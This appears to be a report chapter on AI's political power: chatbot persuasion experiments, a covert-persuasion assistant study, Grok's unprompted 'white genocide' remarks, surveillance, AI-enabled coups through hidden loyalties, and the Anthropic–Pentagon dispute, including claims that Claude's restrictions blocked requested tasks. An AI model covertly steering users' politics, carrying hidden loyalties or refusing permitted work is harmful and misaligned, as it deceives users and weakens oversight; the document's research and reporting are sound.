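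Angry voters might also damage the institutions that protect them. Research on trade and automation has linked lost income to support for anti-establishment parties. *What is Work For?* (2026) reports that workers with a "transactional" attitude to work were somewhat more likely than others to expect AI to harm their country's political system. In Britain, these workers were also more eager to dismantle political institutions than people who value work for its own sake were.

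*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) calls it "simply delusional" to expect democracies to restrain AI companies, because they have always tolerated great private power. This goes too far, since elected British governments once taxed the largest estates at 80%. Drago and Laine make a better historical argument by citing *The Great Leveler*, in which the historian Walter Scheidel concludes that large reductions in inequality have come from war, revolution, state collapse or plague, and hardly ever from deliberate policy. But to avoid becoming politically helpless, voters would need to keep the power to remove their government, rather than to make wealth equal.

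Ordinary people might keep their political power because institutions often outlast the conditions that created them. Britain and the United States kept universal suffrage after they stopped conscripting soldiers. Unequal institutions can be just as durable. Industry had overtaken farming in the British economy by the 1820s, yet the landowner-dominated House of Lords could veto laws until 1911. If automation took only ten or twenty years, courts, constitutions and habit might preserve democracy during the transition, even if voters had no time to pass new protections. It would be harder to preserve people's rights indefinitely afterward, without the economic need that may have supported them. Slow automation would help voters prepare, but they would still face this problem.

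Competition between AI companies could protect living standards whether automation was fast or slow. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations since 1948, with most of the rest going to consumers through lower prices. But low prices are little help to people with no income, and they don't give anyone a say in government. Competition also pushes companies to replace their staff, so the same process could benefit customers and weaken workers' bargaining power.

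However, cheap AI might make political organising easier. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) suggests that widely available AI agents could help citizens' groups draft policy proposals and manage campaigns, though unequal access to them could strengthen elites instead. Better organisation would help people use whatever leverage they still had, but if nobody needed their work, taxes or military service, campaigners could threaten a government with little except protest and the loss of votes.

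## How far AI can persuade a population, 2016–2026

The threat of losing votes constrains a government only if it cannot change voters' minds. If the owners of AI could make most people want what the owners want, elections could continue, but those people would not use whatever leverage they still had against the owners. The fear that a company might use computers to do this spread after 2016, several years before chatbots could discuss politics.

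### Cambridge Analytica and ordinary campaigns

The British consultancy Cambridge Analytica worked for Donald Trump's presidential campaign in 2016. Two years later, newspapers revealed that it had obtained the personal data of millions of Facebook users without their consent. About 270,000 people had installed a personality quiz app that also collected data on their Facebook friends, as many as 87 million people in all. The company had boasted that it could infer each voter's personality and pick the advertisement most likely to persuade them. It shut down within two months of the revelations. Britain's Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, concluded in 2020 that the company had mostly used standard methods and that some of its staff had doubted its claims.

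Nobody has shown that its advertisements changed many votes, and experiments with ordinary campaigns make it unlikely that they did. In these experiments, a campaign picks at random which voters to visit, call or write to, and researchers later compare them with the voters it left alone. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 such experiments in 2018. Their best estimate of the effect of this contact on whom Americans vote for in general elections was zero. Campaigns could sometimes change opinions months before an election, but the effect had faded by polling day. Advertisements may do slightly better. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) gives a realistic estimate of their effect as less than one percentage point.

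Most voters in a general election already know which party they prefer, and they hear from both sides. Unlike a chatbot, an advertisement also can't answer a viewer's objections.

### Chatbots in survey experiments

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 AI models. Each participant rated their agreement with a statement on one of 707 issues, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation in which the model argued for one side. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group that had no such conversation, participants moved an average of 9.4 points towards the model's side, and those who had disagreed at the start moved 15.2 points.

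A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. When the researchers contacted participants again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

Opinions about presidential candidates moved less. In a Nature study published the same week, Hause Lin and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election and matched each with a chatbot that argued for either Trump or Kamala Harris, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Vargiu and Nai report that three rounds of messages moved support by 2–3 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and that about a third of this shift remained a month later. The chatbots had more effect on opponents than on existing supporters. A similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs produced shifts of more than ten points, probably because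 fewer people had a settled view. David Rand, a senior author of both the Science and Nature papers, told Scientific American that the results contradict the usual belief that political opinions are extremely hard to change.

Neither study compared chatbots directly with human campaigners. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) made that comparison in two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video of a person arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for cheaper, in-state college tuition. Others discussed the question with one of four chatbots. The video raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots by 20.3. For a second issue, the minimum wage, a technical fault left the human video blank, so the researchers used a figure from an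 earlier study. After adjusting for differences between the two groups of participants, they estimated the human effect at 5.9 points and the chatbots' effect at 13.6.

In the second experiment, in November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion by 18.7 points, OpenAI's GPT-5 by 15.6, Google's Gemini 3 by 14.7 and xAI's Grok 4 by 11.8. But the experiments compared conversation with advertising as much as machines with people, because the chatbots had far more time than the people in the videos. A typical conversation in the first experiment contained 614 words from the chatbot, several times as many as a person can speak in a minute.

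Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave the human side a better chance. People and AI systems each tried to persuade strangers in typed conversations about British policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, averaged eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

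| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

None of the 275 people in these groups was reliably more persuasive than the AI. Of the participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a person.

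AI can also persuade people to act. In another of these experiments, AI raised more than three times as much money for the charity Save the Children as professional canvassers did. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Tappin, 2026) found that AI conversations increased the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. However, the effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated, so a ten-point shift in opinion is a poor guide to how many votes would follow, which none of these experiments measured.

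### Why chatbots persuade, and what it costs in accuracy

Tailoring messages to each voter, as Cambridge Analytica had promised to do, makes little difference to how persuasive they are. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and sometimes also their age, gender and politics. This added less than half a point on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

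In the Science study, supplying facts worked better than telling stories or appealing to the participant's moral values. Models told to present facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the sets of instructions, each additional checkable claim, whether true or false, went with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to present facts, but only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

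Across all the conversations, 81% of claims were accurate. The researchers estimated that a system combining every technique they had tested would move opinion by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. The falsehoods seem to be a side effect of producing so many claims, because ordering a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. The Nature study included election experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-wing ones, although the chatbots had been instructed to stick to facts.

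Speed and length also gave AI an advantage over the debaters. On average the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it did no better than the coached debaters. They conclude that AI persuades mainly by delivering more information. But coaching led the debaters to make 54% more checkable claims per conversation without making them significantly more persuasive, so the number of claims cannot be the whole explanation.

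Chen and colleagues found no general benefit from telling chatbots to use facts, even though they copied the instructions from the Science study. The instructions helped Claude and Grok but reduced GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Conversations in which the chatbot urged the participant to act, for example by calling a state representative, were associated with larger changes of opinion. This may be partly because a chatbot is more likely to suggest a phone call to someone who already seems to agree. Citing sources and numbers made no difference. The best technique evidently depends on the model, so a company that wanted to persuade people would have to keep testing.

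Such testing does not require a leading AI company. Hackenburg and colleagues trained an AI system on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind the most, then had it choose among at least 12 replies that a chatbot drafted at each turn. This raised the effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training methods also mattered more than size among the leading models. The researchers estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points. Owners of the largest models therefore have only a small advantage in persuasiveness, but a much bigger one in how many people already talk to their assistants every day.

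### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a political question with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. This is overt persuasion, since the conversation is openly about the issue. A company that wanted to influence the public would more likely try stealth persuasion, slipping arguments into people's ordinary use of its assistant. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this approach in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

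They built an assistant with web search, voice conversations and other features of commercial products, and emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to invite them to use it. Participants could bring over their preferences from the assistant they already used. After four weeks in which they got to know the new one, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

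- 1,422 people had an assistant with secret instructions to argue against their own view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions.
- 1,106 people had the same assistant without those instructions.
- 632 people also had the ordinary assistant, but after eight weeks they had one overtly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it comes up naturally in conversations about work, money or automation. AI companies also have a plausible interest in the subject. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chairs a non-profit that has studied cash payments as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

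Under the secret instructions, the assistant could mention basic income only where the conversation already touched on a related subject, at most once per conversation, and in one or two sentences. Participants received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, but they chose what to talk about.

At the end, 2,566 people answered three questions about basic income. The researchers measured the change in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers differ. A shift of 0.36 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the population to a position beyond about 64% of it, while a shift of 0.034 would move them past about 51%.

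| Measure | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in an imagined vote on paying $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical number of words about basic income per conversation | 54 | 212 |

The stealth effect is barely distinguishable from zero overall, and indistinguishable from zero in the imagined vote. The overt effect was measured by a survey immediately after the conversation, so the figures exaggerate the lasting difference. If about 40% of the overt effect survived for a month, as in the Science study, what remained would still be around four times as large as the stealth effect.

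Stealth persuasion did so little partly because many people never encountered it. The researchers had expected almost everyone in the stealth group to hear about basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page, for all three groups. Even so, basic income came up in conversation for only 60% of the stealth group. People mostly use assistants for other things. Economic problems appeared in 1.8% of conversations, and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%. An assistant would have found an opening to discuss immigration in 0.3% of conversations, and abortion in 0.04%.

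Low exposure explains only part of why the effect was so small. Being in the stealth group raised a person's chance of hearing the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on those who heard it, still only a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those whose conversations had offered few, but they were no more persuaded. A passing remark in a conversation about something else apparently persuades people only weakly, even when repeated several times.

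The stealth group was slightly more likely than the control group to say that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. They did not use it any less during the experiment, but the researchers were paying them to continue.

A determined company could do more than this. The experiment's assistant argued briefly and sparingly, on a single issue. The researchers changed only its instructions and did not train it to be persuasive or slant the news summary or search results. Control over what people read has had measurable political effects. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan estimated that the arrival of Fox News on local cable networks increased the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points between 1996 and 2000. An assistant could influence users through its choice of articles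 to summarise, without waiting for a chance to give its opinion, and they might not recognise the choice as an attempt to persuade them. The experiment also lasted only eight weeks, whereas people may use one assistant for years, although weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was growing.

Other features of the experiment made persuasion easier than usual. The payments and suggested topics created more opportunities to persuade, and opinions on basic income are less fixed than opinions on abortion or on a presidential candidate. On balance, the experiment is good evidence that a company cannot change many minds by quietly adding a political argument to its assistant's instructions. It is much weaker evidence about what a company could do if it also controlled the news its users see.

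### Voters and chatbots in the 2026 midterms

AI can influence voters without stealth if they ask it for political advice. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, who spent hours one evening in September 2026 going through his ballot with ChatGPT. ChatGPT told him that it should not try to manipulate his views or tell him how to vote, but it compared the candidates by the criteria he chose. Other voters used chatbots for local races that get little news coverage. Chatbots probably have the most influence in these races, because voters know little about the candidates and have few other sources to check the answers against.

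Johnson called ChatGPT "a people pleaser". Rafael Batista, who studies how AI affects behaviour at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot may select facts that push users further in the direction they already lean, making them more confident without teaching them much. This would reinforce existing divisions instead of winning people over to the owner's side. Shortly before the election, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were also getting facts about voting wrong and recommending candidates.

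Relatively few Americans relied on chatbots for information about the 2026 election. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reported that 8% of adults were doing so, most of them to learn about candidates or issues. The figure comes from a mid-October survey of 5,273 adults (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). Velez and colleagues also cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September, which found that about 0.5% concerned elections or voting and 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* also finds that people ask for information rather than recommendations, and that they ask more often as an election approaches.

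Even if only a small share of chatbot conversations are about voting, they can reach many voters, because someone who uses an assistant hundreds of times a year may need to ask about the ballot only once. Suppose 8% of voters consult a chatbot, all the chatbots favour the same candidate, and they persuade one in twenty of these voters to switch from the other. Then 0.4% of all voters change sides, which changes the gap between the candidates by 0.8 percentage points because each switch takes a vote from one and gives it to the other. Trump won Wisconsin in 2024 by about 0.9 points. Influence on this scale could decide a close election, but it would not let the owners of AI overrule a clear majority. If most voters came to rely on chatbots, the same rate of persuasion would shift the gap by several points.

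Campaigns can also start the conversation. They already send billions of text messages in each American election cycle, and some reportedly use AI to reply to voters. AI conversations by text would bring overt persuasion to people who never ask a chatbot about politics, though they can ignore the messages.

### Grok in South Africa's politics

A real case of steering came to light in May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began telling users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about baseball or sinus treatments. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had made similar claims. People noticed within hours because the remarks had nothing to do with their questions. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, and it began publishing those instructions.

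The Grok episode shows how easily one change can affect the answers that a huge number of people receive. A campaign needs thousands of volunteers to speak to that many voters, and some volunteers might refuse to repeat a false claim or might tell a journalist about it. But Grok was also a very poor persuader. The stealth experiment was limited by how rarely conversations offered a natural opening for its message. Grok brought up its message without waiting for an opening, which made the attempt obvious.

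A company therefore faces a trade-off. An assistant that raises a subject rarely and briefly changes few people's minds, but users notice if it raises the subject often. In research published in October 2026, Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison found that chatbots that seem politically biased persuade people less. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could regularly ask each assistant the same questions and look for changes in the answers, since even hidden persuasion must appear somewhere in them.

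Such audits would be best at detecting sudden changes like the one to Grok. They would be less reliable if an assistant had leaned in one direction from the start, because auditors would need to agree on what a neutral answer looks like. They could also miss answers that a company gave only to certain users. Even if an audit revealed bias, users might have no other assistant to turn to in a country where the government had ordered that bias.

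### What rulers would do with cheap persuasion

Even if persuasion were very cheap, rulers might not try to make everyone agree with them. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) mathematically models what distribution of opinion a ruling elite would want. In each period, the elite chooses between two policies and can carry out its choice only if at least half of the public supports it. If support is too low, the elite can pay to raise it. The cost rises faster than the size of the shift, because the first few people are easier to win over than the rest.

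With only one period to think about, the rule is simple. Let *x* be the share of the public whose minds the elite must change, so that 20 percentage points is 0.2. Suppose that persuasion costs *kx*² and that getting its way is worth 1 to the elite. It will pay for persuasion as long as

*kx*² ≤ 1, which means *x* ≤ 1/√*k*.

If *k* is 25, the limit is 1/5, or 20 points. An elite whose policy has 35% support needs another 15 points for a majority. These cost 25 × 0.15² = 0.56, which is less than the policy is worth, so the elite buys them. If support were 25%, it would need 25 points at a cost of 1.56, which is more than the policy is worth, so it would give up. The public can therefore still stop a policy that more than 70% of people oppose.

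Now suppose AI reduces *k* to 4. The limit becomes 1/2, or 50 points. Even if nobody supports the policy at first, winning over half the public costs 4 × 0.5² = 1, which is what the policy is worth. The elite can now get its way however many people oppose the policy at first.

The elite buys no more support than it needs, so it stops at 50%. Over several periods, it also has a reason to keep the public evenly divided, even by weakening support for its own policy, because it may want a different policy later. Take *k* = 25 again, and suppose that 60% of people support the policy the elite wants today, with an even chance that it will want the opposite policy tomorrow. To reverse the policy, it would have to win over 10 points at a cost of 0.25, so its expected cost is 0.125 if it does nothing now. If it instead spends 0.028 today to lower support to about 57%, it keeps its majority, and the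 expected cost of a reversal tomorrow falls to 0.056. The total is 0.083, about a third less.

Kunievsky proves that over a long period a single elite always either leaves opinion alone or moves it towards an even split, and that it moves opinion faster as persuasion becomes cheaper. He calls this polarization, meaning only that equal numbers of people take each side, not that they hate one another or hold extreme views. An evenly divided public is useful to the elite because a small push in either direction produces a majority. In the extreme case, the elite gets every policy it wants, each with majority support. People would still vote, and outsiders would never see a majority fail to get its way. But people would be helpless by the hypothetical version of the test of political helplessness, because the elite could pay to break up any majority that came to want something else.

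The calculation changes if two elites that always want opposite policies take turns in power. An evenly split public is then dangerous to the governing elite, because its rival can win a majority just as cheaply later. With *k* = 25, if the governing elite's policy has 65% support, the rival could overturn that majority by moving opinion 15 points. If the governing elite raises support to 70%, at a cost of about 0.06, the rival would have to spend 1 to gain 1 and has no reason to try. The governing elite therefore makes the public more united to deter its rival from reversing the policy.

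This protection disappears if persuasion costs very little. When *k* is 2, bringing even a unanimous public to an even split costs only 2 × 0.5² = 0.5. No majority is then large enough to deter the rival, and in Kunievsky's numerical results both elites move opinion back towards the middle. Competition leaves the public somewhat better off because neither elite always gets its way, but with or without it, elites decide what the majority thinks.

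The model assumes that elites can buy opinion and derives what would follow. Its public never becomes suspicious, organises or learns from experience that a policy has failed. Persuading people that prices have not risen is harder than persuading them about a policy they have never thought about. The model does not specify the elite's motives, so it applies equally to rulers seeking support for a sensible reform. Nobody has measured *k*, and the stealth experiment suggests that it is still high for hidden persuasion. A company also stands to lose more from alienating its users the harder it pushes them.

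### Whether rival assistants would cancel out

In the model, only one elite can persuade the public at a time, but in reality people can choose between assistants from several companies. Rival arguments might then cancel out, as rival advertisements do to some extent. The 2024 election experiment is encouraging, because chatbots could move voters towards either candidate. It is also easy to make a small, freely available model more persuasive, so a poor campaign could afford a persuasive chatbot.

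But opposing AI persuasion cancels out only if both sides reach the same people with similar force. Someone who uses only one assistant may never hear the other side's reply. Suppose 60% of the public uses an assistant that argues for a policy, 20% uses another that argues against it, and each shifts its own users' opinions by five points. National support for the policy then rises by two points, because the first assistant adds three and the second subtracts one. Rival campaigns can see each other's television advertisements, but an AI company may not know what a rival's assistant tells its users in private, which makes it harder to respond.

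If people pick assistants that share their politics, the country as a whole might hear balanced arguments while each person hears mostly one side. The public would then be divided and hard to persuade. This would limit any one owner's power, though it might also make it harder for people to form a majority against the owners as a group.

Competition between AI companies protects voters least when the companies want the same thing. Their owners may support different presidential candidates, and their assistants would then favour different candidates too. The owners are less likely to disagree about whether governments should tax AI profits heavily or break up large AI companies. On these questions, all the leading assistants could share a bias without their makers coordinating, and users could not escape it by switching assistants. Voters could still hear the opposing case from newspapers,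 unions, candidates and one another. And overt persuasion would help the owners only if people kept asking the assistants what to think of the companies that make them.

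## AI surveillance and automated force, 2017–2026

A government does not have to persuade everyone if it can find the people who remain unconvinced and stop them from acting together. So far, governments have needed many police, soldiers and officials to read mail, patrol the streets and guard the ruler, and these people may refuse orders.

### Why rulers need people who obey

In August 1991 senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, detained President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home and announced that they were taking power. Formally, they commanded nearly all the armed force in the country. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, held out in its parliament building in Moscow, and tens of thousands of people gathered around it. The plotters told the KGB's elite Alpha unit to prepare to storm the building. Its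 officers expected a massacre and refused, and several army commanders also held back. The coup collapsed the next day.

In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Army against the protesters in Beijing. The government imprisoned him, and other officers led his troops into the city. Refusals stop a crackdown only when so many people refuse that the ruler cannot replace them in time. Rulers therefore have to keep a large number of armed people loyal, many of whom have relatives and neighbours among the protesters.

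Watching a population also takes a lot of work. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and 189,000 informers in a country of 16 million. They still did not prevent the march through Leipzig. AI can do much of what those employees did, such as listening to calls, reading letters and matching faces to files. American prisons have used AI to monitor inmates' phone calls, according to a list of AI incidents reproduced in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025).

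Arresting someone, searching a flat or guarding a prison is harder to automate than surveillance. A drone can follow or kill a protester, but it cannot put anyone in a cell. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) reported in *Embodied AI* that robot hardware lagged behind the AI models that control it, and that armies did not yet widely use fully autonomous robots in combat. As of December 2026, AI could therefore replace many of the people who carry out surveillance, but very few of those who use force at close quarters.

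### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence on whether AI helps a government to suppress protest comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government purchasing contracts and the software records of 7,837 facial-recognition companies. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

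When unrest in an area of China rose by one standard deviation, local police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had hardly risen before the unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to it. But something else, such as a local economic slump, might have caused both, so the researchers also used the weather. Rain or thunder can affect whether people protest on a day when others are protesting elsewhere in the country, and it has no obvious connection with police budgets. When the researchers used only the differences in unrest that weather could explain, the effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38.

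It is harder to tell whether the technology reduced later protests. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might make facial recognition look like a cause of unrest. The researchers instead studied weather that usually brings more unrest and found that it had less effect where the police already owned more AI. One standard deviation more AI cut the effect by about a quarter, so weather that would otherwise lead to eight incidents would lead to about six. Where the police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by at least half. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and public banks.

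The figure of a quarter is imprecise, and in two of the four versions of the calculation it is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The study also relies on news reports about a country that censors its press, although the results were similar for more and less sensitive kinds of unrest.

A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer people, and more of their recruits were desk rather than patrol officers. This is a small step towards a force with fewer officers who might refuse to confront a crowd.

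The suppliers gained as well. Companies that won a first police contract in an area with recent unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49%. Some of these products were for shops and other private customers, and the companies became three times as likely to start exporting. Repression and the AI industry thus helped each other. Beraja and colleagues do not conclude that China's political stability depends mainly on AI, or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression. The companies' owners became richer but did not gain power over the state, and the police decided whom to watch.

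### Surveillance in China and in democracies since 2022

The study's data end before the largest recent test. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against the government's covid restrictions, despite one of the densest camera networks in the world. Police later used phone and camera records to trace some of the protesters, but the government abandoned most of the restrictions within weeks. The protests may not have been decisive, because the spread of the virus and the damage to the economy also gave the government reasons to lift the restrictions. But the protests show that people could still gather in large numbers under heavy surveillance.

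Chatbots could extend surveillance from people's faces to what they write and the trips they book. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a system that would compare Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records. The request is evidence of what an official may have wanted, but OpenAI did not show that anyone had built the system.

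Democracies use similar tools. London's Metropolitan Police reported scanning more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and making 962 arrests as a result. Its cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. The cameras would work just as well with a list of people who had attended a demonstration, so Londoners rely on the rules about who goes on the list to protect them.

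In March 2025 Hungary's parliament allowed the authorities to ban the Budapest Pride march and to use facial recognition to identify and fine those who took part. Well over 100,000 people marched in June anyway, and the police then announced that they would not penalise the marchers. Software could have helped to identify much of the crowd, but identification is a threat only if the government is able to punish the people it identifies. Fining that many people would have been a risk for a government facing an election the following spring.

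### Seizing power with few accomplices

A government that used machines to punish people as well as identify them would have fewer such worries. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a small group seize power without the broad cooperation that coups have always needed. The Moscow plotters failed because they had to ask soldiers for help. A group with capable enough AI could use it in place of soldiers, officials and advisers.

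The paper describes three dangers. A head of state could insist that AI systems in the army and civil service obey him personally, even though the officials they replaced also owed loyalty to the law. Someone who helped build the systems could give them a hidden loyalty, which might go unnoticed while governments and companies adopted them widely. Finally, a few people in one company or government could have sole use of AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design. This last danger would grow if AI took over AI research, because a small lead could then quickly become a large one.

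The proposed safeguards are meant to restore the need for cooperation. Developers would train AI to refuse to help with a coup, even if the company's own executives asked. Outside experts would check models for hidden loyalties, and strong security would make tampering difficult. Several institutions would have access to the most capable systems, so that no small group had them to itself. Governments would require military AI to obey the law, divide control over it, and buy it from more than one supplier.

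No AI-enabled coup is known to have happened, and the armies of 2026 are not automated enough for one to succeed in the way the argument describes. In the most plausible version of the argument, a government could gradually replace soldiers and officials with AI without a secret plot, much as Kulveit and colleagues expect, and a later leader would inherit a state whose staff could no longer refuse orders. Many of the safeguards are weak because they depend on leaders agreeing to limit their own control.

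Such a force could keep rulers in power even if they earned no money from AI, by making revolt too dangerous to attempt. A president or a general could also use it against the owners of AI, so this scenario does not favour those owners in particular.

### AI in the Iran war and the talks on autonomous weapons

Armies have automated the search for targets much further than the decision to attack them. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone footage with AI. Thousands of Google employees signed a petition against their company's part in it, and in 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract. Like General Xu, the engineers could refuse to take part, but the project continued with other companies, including the data firm Palantir.

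The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. During the war, Palantir's version of Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

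The system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) that Amodei said a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. By this account, soldiers could still refuse. But 1,000 targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Many people were presumably checking targets at once, so each may have had much longer, but nobody outside the military knows how long. If they had too little time to examine the machine's suggestions, they could still refuse them but would have had little reason to.

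On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules for autonomous weapons. Their experts have two years to write a text, but the governments have not decided whether it will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had wanted a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. Even a strict treaty might do little to protect citizens from their own government, because the convention behind the Geneva talks applies to wars, including civil wars, but not to riots and similar unrest.

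### Anthropic against the Pentagon

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested whether an AI model's owner or the state decides how the state may use the model. The military began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

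In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses the later court opinion to date what followed. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a "supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

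The label also stopped military contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic told the court that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic also said the department was contradicting itself by treating the company as a danger while wanting it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

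The Pentagon argued that the two prohibitions were unnecessary because laws and military policies already covered them, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance*. It also complained that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once kept it from completing tasks that government users requested. The government told the court that Anthropic might manipulate its models to undermine military systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argues that a company may decline the government's business, but a supplier that the military relies on should not keep control over lawful military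 uses.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had acted under two laws, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its views. She observed that the Pentagon had kept seeking Anthropic's help after the designation, which made little sense if it truly feared sabotage (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, which had remained in force. It found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because of the company's opinions on AI regulation. The majority wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk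 label on Anthropic*, 2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

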